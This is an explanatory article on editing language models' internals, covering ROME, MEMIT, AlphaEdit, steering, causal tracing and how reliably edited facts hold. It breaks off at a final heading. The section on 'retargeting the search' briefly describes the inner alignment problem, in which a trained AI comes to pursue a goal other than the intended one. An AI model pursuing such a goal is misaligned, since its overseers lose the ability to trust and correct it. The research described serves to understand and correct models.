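# Editing a model's internal workings directly: methods, reliability, checks and risks

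## What does it mean to edit a model's internals instead of retraining it?

Model editing means changing what a trained neural network does by altering its internals directly instead of training it further, which is still the usual way to change a network. An editor might overwrite some of the numbers stored in the network so that it gives a new answer to one question, or alter the signals that pass through it while it runs. Most research on editing concerns language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the techniques began with networks that generate and classify pictures.

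### What training changes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the temporary numbers that the calculation produces between a particular input and its output. Overwriting a weight changes how the model processes every later input, while altering an activation affects only the run in progress.

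Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, its hidden state, which then travels through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a part known as the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's hidden state on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks compute, write this as two additions to the hidden state *h*:

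*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

next *h* = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Because each part only adds something, a researcher can examine what one MLP layer added and change only that. MLP layers often seem to recall facts, and most weight edits target them.

To train a network, a program runs it on examples, measures the error, and calculates how a small increase in each weight would change that error. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error (new weight = old weight − step size × slope) and repeats the process many times. No person chooses which weights to change. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

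The common claim that training changes all the weights a little is roughly true of fine-tuning on sample answers, but not of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences instead. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training and found that fine-tuning on sample answers left only 6–15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged.

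Much of that lack of change comes from rounding. Models commonly store weights in a coarse 16-bit format, which loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that the gradients reach nearly all weights, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the effect strong in 16-bit numbers and weak in 32-bit ones. The share of weights that stay the same also varies between models. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), using a count designed for the 16-bit format, found more change in recent models than Mukherjee's team had, including one in which only 36.3% of weights stayed the same. Even when few weights change, the changed weights are scattered through nearly every layer, and the training procedure selects them.

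### Three ways to intervene

In a weight edit, a person or program chooses which weights to change and works out their new values, and the change lasts.

Steering changes a model's hidden states during a run without changing its weights. It uses directions, which are fixed lists of numbers associated with a concept or behaviour, each the same length as a hidden state. For example, given a direction *d* for politeness, one replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + *a* × *d*, where *a* sets the strength. Without this addition, the model behaves as it did before.

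Developers can also build a network so that named concepts sit at known places inside it, and then edit it there, but they have to plan this before training starts.

The boundaries of the subject are a bit arbitrary. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), groups better prompts with parameter editing and intervention on activations as ways to direct a model, although a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. *Editing the Mind of Giants*, by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), counts as knowledge editing some systems that look up corrected facts in an outside store and don't alter the original network.

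### From image generators to language models

Many weight edits use mathematics from 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson separately described how a grid of numbers can act as a memory that takes in one pattern, the key, and returns another, the value. In 2020 David Bau and colleagues applied this to a network that generates pictures. They changed one layer's weights from *W* to *W*′ so that the input pattern for "dome" gave the output for "tree", or *W*′ × (dome) = (tree), while disturbing other patterns as little as possible. The network then drew trees where it had drawn domes. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to networks that label pictures. Around the same time, several groups began editing facts in language models, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues,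 2022) applied Bau's method to language models.

The work on image classifiers shows most clearly why one might edit a model instead of retraining it. Image classifiers pick up accidental rules, such as expecting cows to stand on grass. Training that rule out requires photographs of cows in other places, such as beaches, and the network may still learn some other rule from them because data specifies behaviour only indirectly. An edit changes the rule directly and can need very little data.

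In one test, Santurkar's team wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van, marked the road, and pasted a snow texture over it. Then they changed one layer's weights so that the pattern for snow produced the output that the pattern for road had produced before. The edited classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit caused new errors on only three of 246 ordinary test images that contained snow.

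Another edit corrected a classifier called CLIP, which labeled household objects as iPods if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. The edit mapped the written word to a blank patch, and it removed every such error in the test. Fine-tuning could also fix many of these errors, but it tended to cause others, for example by tying the word "iPod" to whatever object the training picture showed.

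Those test sets were small, so the team also used a program to alter thousands of existing images, making wheels wooden or roads snowy. They scored the edits on held-out images, which had not been used to make or choose the edit. With three examples from one class of object, editing often cut errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. This is good evidence that editing can be precise with little data, at least for image classifiers of that period. However, the editor has to choose a sensible rule. For example, treating snow as road would be a poor idea if the classifier also had to recognize things that only snow distinguishes.

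People usually edit language models because retraining is expensive. A company may want to correct one outdated fact without paying for another round of training or risking other changes to the model.

### Correcting a goal at its source

A much more ambitious hope is to use editing to correct a bad goal or habit where it arises, instead of training against its symptoms. John Wentworth (2022) calls this "retargeting the search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

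The plan assumes that a capable AI develops an internal concept of something people would be glad for it to pursue, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose search process, a part that can take in almost any goal and look for ways to reach it. Researchers with good enough tools would find both and make the concept the search process's goal.

If this worked, it would remove what AI safety researchers call the inner alignment problem, which is that a system trained towards one goal may come to pursue a different one. Somebody would still have to choose the right goal, which Wentworth thinks is hard. Wentworth does not consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

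Commenters on Wentworth's post criticized the assumption about search most. One argued that search takes too much computation to be the main way a system chooses plans. No system can weigh 10^100 plans with 10^15 operations, so it has to rely on learned shortcuts that suggest a few plans worth weighing, and those shortcuts may suit only the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win would be no use if the goal became having as many pawns as possible.

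Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps find a path through a maze wherever the path ends. People also change goals all the time, and Wentworth mentions a colleague whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic eventually agreed that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected real ones to be more closely fitted to what they were trained on.

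The assumption about concepts is also open to doubt. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that the concept one wants to point at may exist inside the network but be too fuzzy to identify reliably. Wentworth's post makes an argument but reports no experiments. The rewiring it describes requires trained networks to contain a search process that can be separated from its goal, and whether they do is an empirical question.

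### Why edits spill over

Researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to change that behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues list this among the main limits of the field.

Editing a network is hard partly because many of its neurons, the individual units in a layer, respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Changing the weights around such a neuron can affect how the model handles all of them.

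Elhage and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to store five features, or separate properties of the input, in only two numbers. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature appeared only rarely, the network could keep all five, in directions spread out like the points of a pentagon. Packing features together this way is called superposition.

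The directions now overlap. Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a push along one feature also moves the reading for each neighbour by 31% as much. This does little harm in normal use, because rare features seldom appear together, but when someone edits the model, it directly causes side effects, or unintended changes in behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long account of deep learning theory, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own. That would help safety edits, but it is a conjecture.

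The opposite problem is that a model can represent one concept in many places. Suppose researchers find a direction that makes a model refuse requests when they add it and comply when they remove it. Barez and colleagues point out that this direction need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and other structures may remain undiscovered. They also mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. An edit can therefore change the right part of a model without removing the old behaviour.

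### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Success on the sentence used to make an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked. Researchers usually look for three properties in an edit. In the standard example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The example appears in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of their paper.

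Efficacy measures whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Given "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model should continue with "Rome". Generalisation measures whether the change holds in other wordings and contexts, so that "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" also leads to Rome. Locality, which some papers call specificity, measures whether everything else is unchanged, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

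The edited GPT-J also gave answers consistent with the edit on less direct prompts. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it recommended a train to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican.

Hsueh and colleagues define these measures formally, using *f* for the original model and *f*′ for the edited one. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts *x*, each with a wanted answer *y*, for which *f*′(*x*) = *y*. Generalisation is the same share over related prompts, such as rewordings. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*). Scoring can be more lenient in practice. On the main measure for CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts built by Meng's team, an edit succeeds if the false answer, "Rome", becomes more probable than the true one, "Paris", even if another word is more probable than both.

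A method can easily do well on one or two of these properties by giving up another. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on each new fact, efficacy was 100% and the fact held in 96.6% of rewordings. But the model favoured the correct answer on only 10.3% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, down from 83.0% before any change. When they kept every weight close to its old value during fine-tuning, the model favoured the correct answer on 78.6% of the neighbouring prompts, but the new fact held in only 47.9% of rewordings.

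Locality is the hardest of the three to measure, because an edit could change the model's response to any other prompt, and a test includes only the prompts someone thought of. Hsueh and colleagues describe an edit that changes the Louvre's location to London. The model might then mention London in unrelated conversations, or become more likely to mention Big Ben when the Louvre comes up, and a standard list of unrelated facts could miss both.

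## How is a single fact rewritten inside a language model?

Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME is the best-known locate-and-edit method. It first looks for the place where a model recalls a fact, then calculates new weights for that place. Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, reuse most of its mathematics.

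### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the object is Seattle, and the relation is being in a city. To find which hidden states matter for recalling the object, they use causal tracing, which runs the model on the sentence without its last word in three ways:

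1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and a program records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they reach the first layer, so the model can't tell what the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.
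3. In the restored run, the program adds noise again but puts one hidden state from the clean run back in its place, then lets the calculation continue.

The program repeats the restored run for every token and layer. If putting a state back makes "Seattle" much more likely, that state carried information needed for that answer. The rise in probability is called the state's indirect effect.

Meng's team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some states just before the answer had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from there. Unexpectedly, so did a second group much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring just one of these states, at layer 15, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage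 points on average.

To see which part of the layers was responsible, the team restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately. They restored ten layers at a time because restoring one alone had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. Some names don't fit this pattern, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

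### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix (a grid of weights), applies a function that suppresses many of the results, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix, *W*. ROME changes only *W*, which it treats as a linear associative memory, a kind of memory described in 1972. The list of numbers that enters *W* is the key, *k*, and the list that comes out is the value, *v* = *Wk*.

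One matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values. If the keys are at right angles to each other, the matrix can return each value exactly. Keys in a real model overlap, so changing one value tends to change others, and an editor has to control these side effects.

ROME computes the key for the Eiffel Tower by running the model on several short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the keys at the last token of each. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the text before the name.

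The value is harder to find. GPT models process text from left to right, so the layer's output at the word "Tower" can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or designer. The same output has to work for all of these questions. ROME keeps every weight fixed and adjusts only the layer's output at that token until the model answers "Rome". It does this with gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used in ordinary training. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

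The penalty does not always work. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### The rank-one update

So ROME does use gradients, but only to choose a target. The new weights come from a formula:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

- *W* is the matrix before the edit and *W*′ the matrix after it.
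- *k* is the subject's key and *v* the new value. *Wk* is the value that the layer returns now, so *v* − *Wk* is the error to correct.
- *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys already in use. It describes which directions ordinary keys point in and how strongly. Meng's team estimated it from 100,000 keys that they collected by running the model on Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The mark ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, while a row times a column gives a single number, so the bottom of the fraction only sets the scale.

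The formula follows from two requirements: *W*′ must return exactly *v* for *k*, and it should fit the old keys and values as closely as it can. Meng and colleagues assume that training left *W* as the best fit to the old pairs, in the sense that *WK* has the smallest possible squared distance from the old values *V*. At the best fit the slope of that distance is zero, which gives *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. The requirement *W*′*k* = *v* brings in an unknown column Λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and the condition becomes *W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ. Subtracting the old condition leaves

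(*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, or *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.

*W*′*k* equals *v* only when Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*), and substituting this value gives the formula. Even without the assumption about training, this *W*′ changes the outputs for the old keys by the smallest total squared amount.

The name "rank-one" means that the whole change is one column times one row. As a result, the edit can push the layer's outputs in only one direction. For any other key *q*, the output changes by α × (*v* − *Wk*), where

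α = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

For the edited key itself, α is 1. For everything else the editor wants it to be 0.

A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. On CounterFact, ROME's edits to GPT-J succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the new fact held in 99.1% of rewordings. The model favoured the correct answer on 78.9% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, only slightly fewer than before the edit. Neither fine-tuning method had made the new fact hold in rewordings while leaving neighbouring subjects largely unchanged. Harder tests have since found many more failures in ROME's edits. Each edit also works in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

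### A worked example

An example with two-number keys shows how an edit meant for one key can also change what other keys return. Let *W* be the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, so that it returns every key unchanged. Let *C* also be the identity, and suppose the editor wants *k* = (1, 0) to return *v* = (0, 2).

At present *Wk* = (1, 0), so the error is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Because *C* is the identity, *C*⁻¹*k* is just *k*, and the bottom of the fraction is 1. The update is the column (−1, 2) times the row (1, 0), which is [[−1, 0], [2, 0]]. Adding it to *W* gives

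*W*′ = [[0, 0], [2, 1]].

This matrix returns (0, 2) for (1, 0), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to *k*, so its α is 0 and the matrix still returns (0, 1) for it.

Because the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with *k*, the edit changes its output too. Its α is 0.6, so the output moves by 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2), which is exactly the value meant for the edited key. If (1, 0) stood for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre, the model would now place the Louvre in Rome too.

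The matrix *C* can reduce this. If the editor adds (0.6, 0.8) once to the old keys that *C* counts, the α for that key falls from 0.6 to about 0.37. But the α for (0, 1), a key the plain edit did not affect, becomes about −0.29.

### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeating it thousands of times severely damages the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to write 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, taken from zsRE, a set of questions and answers. GPT-J's accuracy on the edited questions fell from 26.4% before editing to 21.0% afterwards, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

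Their own method, MEMIT, calculates the change for a whole batch of facts together. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix *K*₁ and the errors to correct in a matrix *R*, and sets

*W*′ = *W* + *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *C*₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old knowledge counts.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT share two aims, preserving old outputs and memorising new ones, but differ in how strictly they enforce the second. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined squared error on old and new facts, so it can miss both aims in part. In the two-number example, with *C*₀ as the identity, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 1). The unintended change in the output for (0.6, 0.8) would also be half as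 large.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, since a change in one layer alters the keys in every later one.

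With the same 10,000 facts, MEMIT raised accuracy on the edited questions to 96.7% and on rewordings to 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, ending at 26.6%.

### Protecting chosen keys

MEMIT's formula trades off preserving old facts against storing new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to avoid this trade-off. Let Δ be the change to *W*, and let *K*₀ hold the keys to preserve. If Δ*K*₀ = 0, then (*W* + Δ)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, so every preserved key returns what it returned before. Each row of Δ must therefore be at right angles to every preserved key. The directions that meet this condition form the null space.

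AlphaEdit computes *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ and its eigenvectors, the directions that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. If the matrix shrinks a direction to zero, no preserved key has a component along it. AlphaEdit puts these directions in the columns of a matrix *U* and forms *P* = *UU*ᵀ. Multiplying an update by *P* removes the part that would change the output for a preserved key. An editor needs to compute *P* only once per model and can reuse it for every edit.

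Now protect (0.6, 0.8) in the two-number example. The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6), so *P* = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]. If the editor still insists that (1, 0) return exactly (0, 2), *P* takes the place of *C*⁻¹ in ROME's formula. The update becomes the column (−1, 2) times the row (1, −0.75), and

*W*′ = [[0, 0.75], [2, −0.5]].

The protected key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.6, 0.8) again. But (0, 1), which the first edit did not touch, now returns (0.75, −0.5). The damage has moved to this key and is larger than before, because its α of −0.75 is greater in magnitude than the Louvre's 0.6. Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction free for an edit.

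Real AlphaEdit is softer than this. Its full update is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹,

where *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on large changes. Because of the penalty, the new value is only approximate. In the two-number example it would move the output for (1, 0) just 39% of the way. Keys in real models have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to satisfy everyone.

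Fang's team represents the knowledge to preserve with 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and with that many keys, hardly any direction is completely unused. The team therefore treats a stretch of up to 0.01 as zero. This makes the guarantee approximate for the sampled facts, and it covers other facts only if their keys happen to lie in the same directions.

The results fit this reading. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, against 65.7% for MEMIT. It also had better locality (67.9% against 51.6%), but locality had been 89.5% before editing, so much nearby knowledge had changed. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found almost the same figures on the original models, but uneven results on newer ones and weaker protection after about 5,000 edits.

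### Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues had some evidence that locating a fact helps identify which weights to change, as the name "locate-and-edit" suggests. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were strongest. But they compared averages over many facts. Tracing places individual facts at quite different depths, and in GPT-J it places many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

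Hase and colleagues tested the connection on individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each one at nine different layers. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits would work better at layers where the fact had a strong tracing effect.

A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

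ROME's average success scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result also held when the team scored rewordings and neighbouring subjects instead, and when they changed the dataset, the model or the method of locating facts.

They also tried tasks that seem closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The clearest link appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose one.

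Hase's team hypothesizes that an edit can override a fact without changing the part of the model that supplies it. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. The hypothesis is slightly odd because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and reordering layers usually damages a transformer badly.

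The finding undermines a common argument in research on how networks work. A researcher edits a component that seems to hold a fact, sees the model's answer change, and concludes that the fact was stored there. If the edit would have worked almost as well ten layers away, its success is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

Causal tracing still has some use, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens. The result also doesn't rule out that MLP layers store facts, since tracing may correctly show where information sits during a run and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work. The experiments covered short English statements and models of up to six billion weights, and other ways of locating knowledge might do better. For someone who only wants an edit to work, it makes sense to try several layers on sample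 facts and pick the one that gives the best results.

### Editors that skip the search

Learned editors use a second network, called a hypernetwork, that learns from many example edits to predict the weight change without first locating the fact. MEND, for instance, takes the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would use and turns it into an update that disturbs the model's other outputs less. Each edit takes only about a tenth of a second, but training the editor takes hours or days.

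Some recent editors combine this idea with formulas like MEMIT's to keep working over long sequences of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the most durable ones, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, all rescale each edit's gradients using a running average and spread over all the edits so far. Their performance collapsed when this step was removed. With the rescaling in place, earlier edits made later ones more likely to succeed, rather than less, as one would expect.

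SERAC, one of the external memories that Hsueh and colleagues survey, uses a classifier to check whether a question relates to any stored correction. If it does, a separate model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

### Models that read in both directions

ROME's choice of key depends on the model processing text from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start with hidden tokens and fill them in using the text on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it.

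In LLaDA, restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight MLP layers recovered 94% of the lost probability. The attention copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position, so the key already depends on how the question is phrased when the MLP layers look up the fact. If the prompt names the object and asks for the subject, the key forms at the object instead.

An edit that uses the key from one sentence misses many other ways of asking the same question. Guo and colleagues produce several versions of the sentence, hiding parts of the relation or adding text around it, and average their keys. They find one value that works for all the versions, then do the same for the reversed question. They update the weights as ROME does, but spread the change over several layers, as in MEMIT.

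This partly fixes the one-directional edits of ROME. On questions that ask for the fact in reverse, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, while published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three points. The team also measured α, the share of an edit that a question activates. In LLaDA, α rose from 0.08 with a single forward key to 0.61 with the full method for reversed questions, and stayed at 0.03 for questions about other subjects. Open-ended questions remained hard. When the team reworded questions that the models had got wrong before editing, the models still got most of them wrong after editing.

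## How well do edited facts hold up?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often score above 95% on the facts they were meant to change, but mostly in tests that are easier than ordinary use. Their success rate drops sharply when researchers ask natural questions and let the edited model write whole answers. It drops further when the answer depends on reasoning from the new fact, or when the model already contains hundreds of other edits.

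### Natural questions and whole answers

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. After a single edit, one test model, a version of Llama trained to reason at length before answering, gave the new answer 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. It often produced the right next word, then returned to the old fact as it reasoned. SCR, a simple retrieval system that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, reached 85% without changing any weights.

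Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, had already found a similar gap and traced its causes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question collections, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Llama 2 then answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, while earlier work had reported about 96%. Results varied widely by method. ROME reached 58.5% and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M reached 61.1%, but GRACE, which stores corrections in an added module, reached 1.2%.

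The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. Most of the drop came from the change in scoring, which also lowered results on older datasets. On zsRE, ROME's score for Llama 2 fell from 96.4% to 74.1% when Yang's team changed only the testing method.

The older tests usually use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer as it goes. Suppose a model has been edited to say that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The test checks whether the model's first token is right, then supplies the correct token whatever the model produced, and checks the next one. A model that starts with the wrong name can still get credit for finishing the right one. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any false claims the model would have added.

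Yang and colleagues measured these effects separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3. With ordinary instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing cut ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the model decide when to stop caused a larger drop, from 78.3% to 55.6% under stricter marking. Some answers kept repeating the right name, and others started well and then went wrong, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". So part of the gap comes from the model failing to stop, which is less serious than not having the fact, though a user would still see a bad answer.

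Teacher forcing also inflates the scores of unedited models. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an unedited Llama 3 scored 45.7% on the new answers with teacher forcing, but produced the exact answer on its own only 18.1% of the time. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, still scores its edits with teacher forcing.

### Does the model absorb the new fact?

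A model can give the right answer once and a different one when the question changes slightly. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for this after single edits. They wrote several rewordings of each question and sampled several answers to each. Their uncertainty score, *U*, averages two things: how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same, and how much their meaning shifts between wordings. They report the relative growth,

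Δ*U* = (*U* after − *U* before) / *U* before.

Uncertainty rose in every combination of model, dataset and method tested. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it rose by 12% to 86%. In one example, an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams got perfect scores for success and locality. But when prompted about his teammate Stephen Curry, who had played for only one team, the edited model generated the claim that Curry had won a championship with Toronto.

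People also graded answers to 20 main questions and some related ones, and the methods that raised uncertainty more got lower grades. That comparison covers only three methods, so it is weak support for the measure. Uncertainty also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, one of the methods tested, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Some of the rise may therefore come from contradicting what a model learned in training, rather than from changing its weights.

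Gu, Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by editing 1,000 facts into Llama 3 and then giving it multiple-choice questions that listed both its old answer and the new one. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the list.

| Editor | Exact new answer to an open question | New answer chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
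| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over to the new format, while those of RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly did not. But AlphaEdit's edits were easy to reverse. The edited model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, but only 5.9% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer that the model had written before the edit. The unedited model chose the new answer 14.0% of the time under the same conditions, so the edit had made the model more easily swayed by a passage supporting its old answer.

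Gu, Huang and colleagues conclude that such edits make the model imitate the target answer without replacing the memory behind it. This conclusion goes a bit beyond the evidence. A multiple-choice question shows the model its old answer, which may lead the model to give it again, and there is no strong reason to think that choosing from a list reveals what a model has stored better than a written answer does. But a user could create much the same situation by mentioning the old fact in a question.

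### When one fact changes others

Suppose someone edits a model so that Maria's employer changes from Siemens to Toyota. In the model's answers, her employer's headquarters should then be in Japan and her company should have a different head, but her birthplace should stay the same. It is unclear whether she has moved house, and the model should probably not invent a move. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.

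Two collections of test questions, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), drew attention to how often an edit fails to carry over to facts that depend on the edited one. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts, including at least one that the edit changed. For example, answering "Who runs the company that Maria works for?" requires knowing both Maria's employer and that company's chief executive.

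Ren and colleagues tested the reasoning model on such dependent questions, along with questions that use another name for the subject or ask for the fact in reverse. The model answered 18.0% correctly after one ROME edit and 8.9% after one AlphaEdit edit. SCR, the retrieval system, scored 41.9%. Both SCR and ROME scored about half as high as they did on the direct questions, so having the new fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will work out what follows from it.

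Fair tests of ripple effects are also hard to write. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated questions automatically from patterns in a database of facts, and found that scores on related facts trailed scores on direct edits by up to 24%. But one of their rules is that spouses share a citizenship, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian should make her husband Australian too. This is often true of couples but doesn't follow from the edit, and a model that left her husband's citizenship unchanged would be right. The paper also covers only versions of GPT-2, which did badly even on the direct questions. With ROME on the medium-sized version, the word-overlap score was 16.4 out of 100 for direct questions and 8.7 for related ones.

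### Which other facts change

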